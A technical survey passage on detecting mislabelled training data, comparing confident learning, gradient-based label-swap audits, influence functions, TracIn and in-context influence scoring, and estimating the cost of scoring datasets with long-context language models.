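Some commercial services return a probability only for the token they generate. For GPT-4 and PaLM 2, Nahum and colleagues therefore assigned the remaining probability to the other label. This produces a complete table when there are two labels, but with three or more, the auditor would not know how to divide the remainder.

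No published study appears to have used in-context probabilities for confident learning. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) starts from similar probabilities, computed with prompts whose examples may be mislabelled, but aims to predict new labels well despite the errors. *TabICLv2* (2026) provides some encouraging evidence. It describes a model that predicts labels for tabular data from examples in its input, without changing its weights. When its developers replaced up to half of the labels in six datasets with random ones, the model's performance tended to fall less than that of methods based on decision trees. However, the test measured prediction rather than error detection, and it used only random errors.

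### Frequent and systematic errors

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports the most thorough test against human review. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. The original release did not define these categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own definitions. Seven student annotators then checked every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed the doubtful cases.

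They found that about 10.5% of all labels were wrong, and that the error rate in the letter category was 31%. Of the 3,878 "letters" that received a new label, 84% were memos.

Larson and Leach trained eleven models on the original labels, some using the page image, some the text and some both. They then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, of which 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label according to the review. The table shows the range across the models.

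| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Error rate estimated by confident learning | 2.0–6.0% |
| Share of pages flagged | 2.2–6.6% |
| Precision of the flags | 40–57% |
| Recall of the flags | 10.5–22.8% |

The method therefore missed more than three quarters of the wrong labels. The models had learned to predict the mistakes, so their probabilities did little to reveal them. For example, hundreds of pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 of these pages in the test set, including the 11 with a different label. An audit based on these predictions would flag those 11 pages and miss the 43 wrongly labelled "advertisement".

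LayoutLMv3 had the highest test accuracy, 94.8%, but the lowest estimated error rate and the lowest recall, so a more accurate model did not solve the problem. Its accuracy was measured against the faulty labels, so some of it may come from reproducing their errors. Its very confident predictions may also have raised the thresholds, as in the kitchen-knife example.

LayoutLMv3 ranked the pages no worse than the other models did. Among the 4,719 most suspicious pages in each model's ranking, Larson and Leach found that 39% were mislabeled for LayoutLMv3 and 34.5% to 40% across all eleven models. These percentages are also the recall, because there were 4,719 wrong labels in total. Reading further down the list would have found about two to four times as many errors as the default flags did, depending on the model. Simply flagging every page where the prediction disagreed with the label also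 had higher recall than the default flags, between 23.5% and 38.4%, at similar precision.

Two other features of the dataset don't convincingly explain the poor result. The first is that about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, which makes the predictions less independent than they should be. But recall was lowest for emails (5%), which have few duplicates, and was 36% for specifications, which have the most. The second is that about half of the wrongly labelled pages in the whole dataset fit none of the 16 categories, which violates the theorem's first condition. But the method found these pages about as often as the ones reviewers could relabel.

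The review is also an imperfect standard, because its own criteria describe the boundary between letters and memos as frequently unclear. Some of the "errors" may therefore reflect a different convention. Even so, a low estimate does not prove that a dataset is clean. When Larson and Leach repeated the procedure with corrected labels, it still flagged between 0.9% and 3.8% of the pages, so a result of 3% could have come from either the original or the corrected labels.

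A text dataset gave a similar result. *CLEANANERCorp* (2024) ran cleanlab on ANERcorp, an Arabic dataset of names of people, places and organisations, and cleanlab flagged 1,945 possible errors. An annotator then reread the whole dataset, and the final number of corrected and added labels was 9,605, or about 6.4% of the dataset. Even if every flag was right, cleanlab found only about a fifth of the mistakes.

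### Flags on images that people find easy

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, asked whether confident learning picks out images that people find hard to label. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and ran the method on the test images, each of which many people had labelled for a separate project called CIFAR-10H. They measured human uncertainty as

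uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the recorded label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If everyone chooses the recorded label, the uncertainty is 0. If everyone agrees on a different label, it is 2, which suggests that the recorded label is wrong. If 70% choose the recorded label and 30% choose one other label, it is 0.6.

More than 30% of the images that confident learning flagged had an uncertainty of 0, so these were false alarms by any reasonable standard. Zhang and Evans also looked at lists of flagged images of different lengths. On every list, fewer than a quarter of the images had an uncertainty above 0.5, their threshold for counting an image as uncertain.

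The second figure is weaker evidence against the method. Confident learning is meant to find wrong labels, and an image can be hard to recognise but correctly labelled. CIFAR-10 also has few mislabelled test images, so even a good detector would have low precision on a long list. The images with zero uncertainty are a more serious problem, because they show that the classifier was often confidently wrong about images that people agreed on. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) includes similar cases, such as a correctly labelled photograph that shows only a small part of an old sewing machine.

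### The label-swap audit

Li and colleagues developed a method for auditing a model that has already memorised its wrong labels. It uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change each of the model's weights. For each example, the label-swap audit takes the following steps:

1. It computes the gradient for the recorded label in a few of the model's layers, drops the signs and divides by the total. The result, called the gradient allocation, records where the example would change the model but not by how much.
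2. It compares this allocation with the average allocation of every class and finds the most similar other class.
3. It computes the allocation again with that class as the label.
4. It flags the example if the new label fits its class better than the recorded label fits its own.

The division in the first step makes the method work on memorised labels. The gradient for a label with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. When a model has learned to give a wrong label a probability of 0.999, the gradient is tiny, so scores based on its size look normal. Dividing by the total cancels this factor and leaves the gradient's pattern. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, the audit had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, far above that of the loss.

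Li and colleagues compared the audit with confident learning on 11 image datasets with label errors. Both methods scored the same 5,000 examples from each dataset.

| Measure | Confident learning | Label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | four further trainings | the trained model |
| Average AUROC | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| Average precision of the flags | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Flagged share, relative to the true error rate | 93% | 74% |
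| Flags on clean CIFAR-100 labels | 4.6% | 1.0% |

The difference in AUROC is not statistically significant. The label-swap audit raises fewer false alarms, but confident learning finds more of the errors, on average about 78% compared with 70%. The gap is much wider on CIFAR-10H, where confident learning found about 65% of the errors and the label-swap audit found 24%. In that test, each image had one random person's label, and 5.2% of the labels were wrong. An auditor who wants to delete examples automatically would prefer the label-swap audit, while one who can pay people to reread the flagged examples may prefer confident learning.

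Training on the cleaned data gave almost the same accuracy with either method, 90.2% after the label-swap audit and 90.3% after confident learning. Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many examples to reach that accuracy.

A label-swap audit of all 50,000 examples takes about two and a half minutes, roughly ten times faster than confident learning, which takes 23 minutes. Li and colleagues report a difference of about 100 times, but their 14-second figure for the audit covers only 5,000 examples, while confident learning's four training runs give predictions for all 50,000. The audit also needs a trained model, which took about half an hour to produce, so someone who starts with only a dataset would save little or no time.

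The label-swap audit has a clearer advantage when annotators confuse similar classes. Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class. The label-swap audit reached an AUROC of 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, while confident learning reached 0.919 and 0.691. On CIFAR-100, only 56% of the labels that confident learning flagged were actually wrong. These errors depend only on the class, as the theorem requires, so confident learning probably did worse because the classifiers learned the repeated mistake and gave misleading probabilities.

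Li and colleagues compared the label-swap audit with confident learning only on images. On nine text settings with about 40% wrong labels, the audit's average AUROC was 0.72. The audit also requires a model's weights and the labels it was trained on, so it can't replace in-context scoring for someone who has only a dataset and a base model.

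## What do influence-based methods add?

The methods described so far estimate whether a recorded label fits its text. Influence methods add an estimate of how training on an example changes a model. A wrong label on an odd, isolated text may hardly affect other predictions, while a plausible-looking mistake in a common kind of request may affect many.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 takes 50,000 retrainings. Influence functions estimate the same effect from one trained model, and a newer group of methods estimates something similar by placing the example in a prompt. Most tests on wrong labels used trained models rather than prompts, and most of those used small image datasets.

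### The influence function

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on the model's loss for another example z′:

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It shows how that loss would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. Training on z moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
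- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, enlarges the effect of z in directions where the loss is flat, because the other examples do little to hold the weights in place there.
- ∇L(z′) converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on z′.

A positive result means that giving z more weight would raise the loss on z′, so z harms that prediction, while a negative result means that z helps. Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses these meanings.

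To illustrate the formula, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is the rating it predicts for every film. Its training data contains the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, where the 7 is a typing error. With a loss of ½(θ − y)², the best prediction is the mean, 3. The gradient θ − y is 1 for each rating of 2 and −4 for the 7, and H is 1. Removing one example z from n examples changes the weights by about (1/n) × H⁻¹∇L(z), so the estimated change from removing the 7 is −4/5 = −0.8. Retraining without the 7 gives a mean of 2, a change of −1, so the estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size.

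The calculation is much harder for language models because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store or invert. Researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes a related approximation that works on models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi note that this is rarely true of neural networks, so the estimates can differ from the results of retraining.

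### Why wrong labels influence themselves

To look for wrong labels, researchers usually compute self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. They ignore the minus sign, so a high score means that training on the example makes its own label much more probable. Similar examples support a correct label, so the model would predict it fairly well without training on it. An isolated wrong label has no such support, so the model can learn it only from that example.

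In the ratings example, self-influence is the square of the gradient, which is 16 for the 7 and 1 for each 2. If three of the five ratings are 7 by mistake, the mean rises to 5, the self-influence of each 7 drops to 4, and that of each correct rating rises to 9. An auditor would then reread the correct ratings first. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains why self-influence works well in tests with random errors. Randomly mislabelled examples differ from one another as well as from the correct ones, so the model's fit to each wrong label depends mostly on that example itself. Systematic errors support each other's labels, as the three 7s do here.

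Self-influence resembles a likelihood score, but it also depends on how unusual the text is. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, it equals

(1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and x is the list of numbers that represents the text. The first factor is large when the model predicts the label badly. The second is large when the text has features that few other examples share. Between two emails whose labels are equally improbable, the one with stranger wording will rank higher, even if its label is correct.

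The second factor can still be useful. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reports a test on 4,147 emails after researchers flipped 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrong or ambiguous. Their audit looked for existing errors rather than planted ones, though checking 20 images reveals little about the method's recall.

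### Tracing influence through training

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows the model through training and adds up how much each use of an example lowered the loss on another one. Replaying every step would take too long, so in practice they use checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save during training:

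TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η_i × ∇L_i(z) · ∇L_i(z′),

where the sum runs over the checkpoints, η_i is the size of the training steps around checkpoint i, and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If they do, a training step on z also lowers the loss on z′. The sign convention is therefore the reverse of the one above, and a positive score means that z helps. For self-influence, the dot product becomes the squared length of the example's own gradient.

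Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs also used to test confident learning. They changed 10% of the training labels, choosing for each image the wrong class with the highest probability under a model trained on the correct data. This is a harder test than random changes. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, so at least 40% of those images were mislabelled. The top 20% ranked by influence functions contained less than half of the errors. Garima and colleagues used only the model's last layer for both methods, since computing influence functions for more layers would have taken too much compute.

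The choice of checkpoints matters because gradients shrink once a model has memorised its labels, and this model eventually fitted 99.6% of them. An early checkpoint was better at exposing mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one at exposing trucks, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. In a separate test on MNIST, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint matched the full calculation better than scores from the last one. Yet according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), researchers often use only the last checkpoint to save computing time. An auditor who plans to use TracIn should save several checkpoints from the start.

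TracIn also treats duplicates differently from influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example. If a dataset contains the same harmful example twice, removing one copy may change nothing, so influence functions can give both copies scores close to zero. TracIn scores each copy by its effect during training.

### Measuring influence with a prompt

The in-context version reverses leave-one-out scoring and needs no gradients. The auditor puts one candidate example in the prompt and measures how much it changes the log-likelihood of the correct answers to other examples.

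*One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to choose instruction-tuning data, with a method called NUGGETS. The method evaluates each candidate training example on 1,000 test examples drawn at random from Alpaca. A test example's zero-shot score is the average log-likelihood per token of the correct answer given only the request. Its one-shot score is the same average with the candidate and its answer placed before the request. The candidate's golden score is the share of test examples whose one-shot score is higher than their zero-shot score.

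The golden score ignores how much each answer improves or worsens. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measure the size of the change. They start from instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the perplexity of an answer given its request divided by its perplexity without the request. An IFD of 0.5 means that seeing the request halves the perplexity. The in-context influence of candidate a on test example b is the drop in difficulty when a is in the prompt:

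ICI(a → b) = IFD of b without a − IFD of b with a.

They then average over the test examples, giving more weight to those whose requests differ from the candidate's:

weighted ICI(a) = average of [(1 − cos(a, b)) / 2] × ICI(a → b),

where cos(a, b) measures the similarity of the two requests' embeddings and is 1 when they are identical. The weights reward candidates that teach something more general than how to answer near-copies of themselves. Instead of using one fixed test set, Han and Huang choose test examples for each candidate by grouping its nearest neighbours and taking the most complex request from each group.

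Suppose the candidate is "What is the capital of Australia?" with the wrong answer "Sydney". All the figures in this table are invented.

| Test request | Correct answer | IFD without candidate | IFD with candidate | ICI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.15 | 0.40 |
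| In which city does Australia's parliament meet? | Canberra | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.60 | 0.15 |

The candidate shows the model that answers should be short, which helps with the first two requests, so its golden score is 2/3 even though its answer is wrong. Its weighted influence is (0.010 + 0.060 − 0.090) / 3 ≈ −0.007, which correctly marks it as harmful overall. But the weighting suits data selection better than auditing, because a wrong answer does most of its damage to similar requests, which get the lowest weights. Without weights, the average influence would be −0.12.

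### Do high scores pick out good training data?

Li, Hui and colleagues scored all 52,002 examples in Alpaca with LLaMA 7B and fine-tuned the same model on different parts of the dataset. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Training examples | Number | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| all | 52,002 | 25.4% |
| golden score up to 0.5 | 9,542 | 11.0% |
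| golden score above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.5% |
| golden score above 0.85 | 619 | 28.2% |

The low-scoring group was larger than the group above 0.8, so its poor result can't come from having too little data. However, the model trained on it wrote answers less than half as long. GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers, so the poor result may reflect short answers as well as wrong ones.

The scores also depend heavily on the model. In the same Alpaca dataset, 3,730 examples had a golden score of 0.5 or less with Llama 2, but only 78 did with Mistral 7B. We therefore can't estimate the number of errors by counting low-scoring examples.

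Han and Huang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the 10% of examples that their method selected from each of two datasets. In all four cases, the model did better than one trained on the full dataset. Choosing examples with a high IFD did almost as well, and slightly better in one case. IFD is close to PVI with the sign reversed, so a high IFD means that the request did little to make the answer more probable. An auditor who ranked examples by PVI would therefore treat many of these valuable examples as the most suspect.

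Difficulty and influence were only moderately related in their data, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.26. (The paper's abstract calls the relationship negative, but the reported figures are positive.) The hardest tenth and the most influential tenth of the examples shared 10% of their members on one dataset and 14% on the other, compared with 10% expected by chance. Both research teams measured only the quality of the fine-tuned models, so neither NUGGETS nor weighted ICI has a reported precision or recall for finding wrong answers.

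### When does prompting agree with gradients?

If placing an example in a prompt has much the same effect as training on it, in-context scores could replace gradient calculations, which take more compute. Some theoretical work supports this by showing that, in a simplified transformer, reading an example changes the model's output much as a training step would. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* by ranking training examples first by golden score and then by the dot product of gradients. The test examples always came from Alpaca. The table shows the rank correlations between the two methods.

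| Source of the training examples | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| questions about a given text | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| questions without a text | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| unstructured pretraining text | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The rankings agreed reasonably well only when the training and test examples had the same type of task, and even then agreement fell as the content became less similar. When the tasks differed, the rankings agreed poorly even when the content was similar. To find the cause, Jiao and colleagues also measured the effect of one actual training step on each example. These results correlated with the gradient scores at 0.57 to 0.88, whatever the source of the examples. The least reliable assumption is therefore that a prompt acts like a training step.

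An audit of a single dataset usually meets the condition that the tasks be similar, but the agreement concerns one example at a time. In a simpler experiment with linear regression, the agreement broke down as Jiao and colleagues added more examples to the prompt. It therefore offers little support for treating a prompt with hundreds of examples as a substitute for fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned Pythia 1B on 700 examples from each of several bands of the two rankings. Each gradient band had the same number of examples as the matching golden-score band. GPT-4 Turbo compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of the original model.

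| Golden-score band | Win rate, in-context ranking | Win rate, gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| above 0.5 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| above 0.8 | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| above 0.85 | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| above 0.9 | 51.8% | 56.0% |

The two methods gave similar results, and scoring Alpaca took 10 GPU hours with prompts and 90 with gradients. However, as the last row shows, the examples with the highest in-context scores produced a worse model than those with the lowest.

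Two methods with similar win rates may still flag different examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods that use gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words, but did not include in-context probing. Methods that used different kinds of information ranked the training data very differently, and one method's scores usually did poorly at predicting which of two examples another would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods can still perform alike on a downstream task if they agree on enough of these pairwise comparisons.

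### A useful example can be wrong

An auditor shouldn't treat low influence as a sign of error. If a dataset contains 200 similar reviews with correct labels, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so its influence is near zero. A wrong example can also have a positive score, as the answer "Sydney" did, because it shows the model the format or the kind of task.

A drop in the probability of labels known to be correct is a better signal. Suppose the auditor has checked that "How should I store kitchen knives?" is harmless, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.95. Adding the mislabelled request about sharpening a knife to the prompt lowers the probability to 0.70, a loss of 0.44 bits. Repeating this with other checked requests would show how widely the mistake affects the model's predictions. Some of these requests should closely resemble the candidate. All of them should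 be checked, because unchecked labels may contain the same mistake.

Combining this measure with leave-one-out scores seems sensible, though these studies did not test the combination. Among the examples with low scores, the auditor could first reread those that harm predictions on checked examples, then decide from the text whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one.

### Do influence scores find the right examples?

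In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that they mostly don't. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on datasets with several classes, then checked whether the training example with the most influence on a new example belonged to the same class. They compared three gradient-based methods with a simpler one that looks for training examples that produce similar internal states in the model.

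| Task | Classes | Gradient-based methods | Similar internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| emotions in sentences | 5 | 27–44% | 89–92% |
| grammatical transformations | 10 | 14–54% | 100% |
| arithmetic problems | 10 | 94–99% | 100% |

The gradient-based methods also did poorly at tracing harmful answers to harmful training examples when those were rare.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. First, the usual approximations add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and in very large models the resulting inverse may do little more than rescale the gradients. Second, gradients become unstable as fine-tuning converges. Third, changes in a model's weights may not reflect changes in its behaviour. As evidence, they show that fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved the weights equally far, although only the harmful data made the model unsafe. This last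 argument is weaker than the others because influence functions take into account the direction of a weight change, which distance doesn't measure.

The test also assumes that the most influential example belongs to the same class as the test example. This need not be true, because an example of anger might teach a model something about sadness by contrast. The assumption also favors methods that look for similar examples, since it defines the correct answer by similarity.

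Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, dealt with this by retraining. They took a training corpus and removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive like "himself". They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the reduced one. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since this difference suggests that the removed sentences had taught the first model the property. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

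To focus the scores on the property, they subtracted each sentence's influence on an incorrect version of the test case, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the correct one. The best results for the largest models were about 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for reflexives. For facts, such as which country a city is in, the best results were 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

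Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." An auditor who traces a wrong prediction back to its most influential examples will therefore probably find many that are related to the mistake but contain no error.

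In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC was the most reliable approximation. It did best on all four grammatical patterns and came close to the best on facts, where TrackStar led. Comparing gradients without a Hessian, as TracIn does, was consistently the weakest approach. Li, Zhao and colleagues did not test K-FAC, so some of the failures they found may come from the approximations they chose. But even K-FAC did not always beat BM25, an ordinary keyword search, which found the reflexive sentences perfectly. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models, one training run for each setting and text without planted label errors, so their ranking may not hold when auditing for wrong labels.

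## What happens when the dataset does not fit in the context window?

A dataset of 100,000 examples with 300 tokens each contains 30 million tokens. A window of one million tokens holds about 3,300 of these examples, or 3.3% of the dataset, so the model cannot predict each label from all the others. The auditor has to choose which examples to show the model for each prediction. That choice affects how much compute the audit needs and which contradictions it can find.

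Filling the window again for every target is expensive. With 100,000 prompts of a million tokens each, this takes 100 billion input tokens, which would cost $800,000 at the $8 per million that Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude does not return log-probabilities, so this price and those below only give a sense of scale.

### Sharing one context

Most of this work is repeated if every target follows the same examples. As *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) explains, a model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. When another prompt begins with the same text, the software can reuse those results and process only the rest. If the auditor puts the shared examples first and the target last, the model processes 300 new tokens per target instead of a million.

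The model still has to compare each new token with every token before it, including the cached ones. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen et al., 2025) gives the attention computation as proportional to n² for a fresh prompt of n tokens, and to ct + t² for t new tokens after c cached ones. Processing 300 new tokens after a million cached ones takes about 300 million comparisons. Processing them all as a fresh prompt takes about 500 billion, since each token attends only to earlier ones. Sharing the context therefore cuts the attention computation by a factor of about 1,700, but the remaining computation still doubles when the context doubles. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from a cache, so the bill would fall from $800,000 to about $20,000.

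The auditor has to score the 3,300 examples in the shared context in a second pass, with a context made of other examples, because the first prompt already contains their labels. This adds only about 3% to the computation. Strict leave-one-out scoring gains much less from a cache, because removing the target example changes the cached results for everything after it. On average, the software could reuse only half of the prompt.

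Caching can also change a model's output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), caching multiplied throughput by 1.0 to more than 5, depending on how much text the prompts shared, but it also changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts. Small numerical differences can build up over a long answer, so the effect on the probability of a single label is probably smaller. An auditor should still score a sample with the cache off and avoid mixing cached and uncached scores in one ranking.

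For models with downloadable weights, there may be an option that takes much less compute. A language model processes text from left to right, so one pass over a prompt full of labelled examples gives the probability of every label, given the examples before it. The coherence measure of Qiu and colleagues is made up of these probabilities. Thirty prompts of a million tokens each would cover the whole dataset, so the model would process 30 million tokens instead of 100 billion. The first few labels in each prompt would have little context, but a second run with the examples in reverse order would correct that. For the other labels, leaving out the later examples should make little difference. No published study appears to have tested this shortcut for finding label errors.

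### Advertised and usable length

Most leading models now have advertised context windows of about a million tokens. The figures in this table come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the website AI Toolbox (for Gemini), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, DeepSeek and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

| Model | Advertised window, in tokens | 300-token examples that fit | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | up to 1 million | 3,300 | closed |
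| GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million, at most 922,000 for input | 3,100 | closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.05 million, shared with output | 3,500 | closed |
| Kimi K3 | 1 million | 3,300 | downloadable |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 1 million | 3,300 | downloadable, base model |
| Gemma 4 31B | up to 256,000 | 850 | downloadable, with a base version |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base looks like the best match for in-context scoring because it has a long context window, open weights and no assistant training. But with 284 billion parameters, it is too large for a single ordinary graphics card.

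A prompt that fits in the window may still be too long for the model to use well. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), Velvet-14B, an Italian model with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, scored 85.5% on a set of long-context tests at 4,000 tokens, 34.4% at 16,000 and zero at 32,000. Qwen3-8B's score fell only from 94.8% at 4,000 tokens to 91.0% at 32,000.

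Stronger models also lose accuracy, but the loss depends on the task. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged the scores over prompt lengths, with more weight on the longest. On a task that hides eight linked passages in a long text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 49.7 over lengths up to a million. Google advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's long window, a figure that probably comes from simpler tests. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.3 over the full range when it had to classify a new text using labelled examples in the prompt.

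In an audit, a model may learn the general labelling rule from 3,000 examples and give sensible scores to most labels, but overlook the one example that contradicts the target.

In ATLAS, the scores of models that reason before answering declined less as inputs got longer. Eleven of the fifteen lost less than 25% of their overall score when the range of lengths grew from 128,000 tokens to a million, while models that don't reason lost between 19.8% and 60.5%. In-context scoring uses a label's probability without any reasoning, so the models that don't reason are the better guide to how it would perform at these lengths. Some of the losses may have occurred because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of any prompt that exceeded a model's window.

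The problem can start well below a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median drop of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models answering questions about documents. Llama 3.1 70B, a version of the model used in much of the research on ICM, lost 27.7 points. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the easier tasks at 128,000 tokens but failed as the tasks became harder. Neither paper measured how well a model finds wrong labels, so an auditor should plant known contradictions at various distances from their targets and check whether the scores change.

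### How many examples help?

Many audits don't need a full context window. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested models on detecting illicit promotion, accuracy levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples when there were two labels, but was still rising at 128 when there were more. On tabular data, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% and o3-mini by about 1.8%, though o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. A model trained specifically to use many examples gained more than 15%.

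More examples can also make results worse. When *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) raised the number from 128 to 1,024 for Qwen2.5-72B, results improved on two open-ended tasks but fell somewhat on MultiNLI and on a task of choosing how a text continues. With 128 examples, selecting them instead of drawing them at random raised accuracy on MultiNLI from 61.6% to 77.3%.

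Where the examples appear in the prompt matters too. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moved the whole block of examples to different places in the prompts of ten open models. Placing it early generally gave more accurate and more stable predictions, while placing it at the end of the user's message often changed predictions without improving them. A shared cache also requires the examples to come first.

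For a dataset with two labels, several short contexts may therefore be a better use of money than one long one. At the prices above, scoring all 100,000 targets with a shared context of 32 random examples would cost about $430, so using ten such contexts would cost less than a quarter as much as using one context of 3,300 examples.

### Which examples should share a prompt?

Averaging over several random contexts works well for labels that break a common pattern, because almost any sample of the dataset shows the pattern. But it works poorly when the only evidence against a label is one other example. Suppose two annotators gave opposite labels to nearly the same request. A random context of 3,300 examples includes the conflicting request only 3.3% of the time, so the auditor would need 21 contexts for an even chance of including it and 89 for a 95% chance. Even if one context out of ten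 includes it and lowers the target's score by 3 bits, the average falls by only 0.3 bits.

Retrieving the target's nearest neighbours solves this problem when the conflicting texts are similar. But neighbours often share mistakes, which the model tends to copy, and a search by text similarity can miss conflicts between examples with different wording. If one annotator treats all questions about weapons as harmful and another treats them as harmless, a request about hunting rifles and one about antique swords may never appear in the same prompt. Each target also needs its own prompt, so the cache saves little, and using fifty neighbours per target would cost about $12,000.

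Golchin and colleagues propose a compromise in which each prompt contains a large cached set of random examples followed by the 20 examples most similar to the target. In tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on prompts of up to 200 examples, this method consistently did better than random examples alone and at least matched the best alternative, while reducing computation by up to a factor of ten. With 180 cached examples, it would cost about $6,100 for the 100,000 targets.

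They also found that choosing all the examples by similarity brings little further benefit as the prompt grows. On a task with 50 types of question, accuracy hardly changed beyond 50 similar examples, but with random examples it kept rising up to 200. The most similar examples are the most useful, and later ones are increasingly like random ones. These results are about prediction accuracy, but they suggest that 20 neighbours could be enough to expose a nearby conflict.

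In another version, Golchin and colleagues choose the cached examples by clustering. They group the texts to be classified, find the centre of each group and select the available examples closest to it. In an audit, the texts to be classified are the dataset itself. The resulting context covers the main topics and can be reused for every target, but its examples are typical, so it will rarely include an unusual one that conflicts with the target. To look for contradictions, an auditor could instead put an entire cluster into one prompt and score its labels in a single pass. This would put similar examples in the same context, but it would miss conflicts between clusters.

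### Why ICM is so slow

Scoring the recorded labels once takes one forward pass (one run of the model over a prompt) for each label. ICM needs far more passes because it searches for better labels. Whenever it tries a change, it recalculates the mutual predictability of the whole set, which takes a pass for every example labelled so far. If it labels n examples one at a time, the set contains n/2 examples on average, so the search needs at least n²/2 passes. That is about 33,000 passes for 256 examples and 5 billion for 100,000. The prompts also grow with the set, so doubling the dataset multiplies the number of passes by four and the number of tokens by eight, as long as the prompts still fit in the context window.

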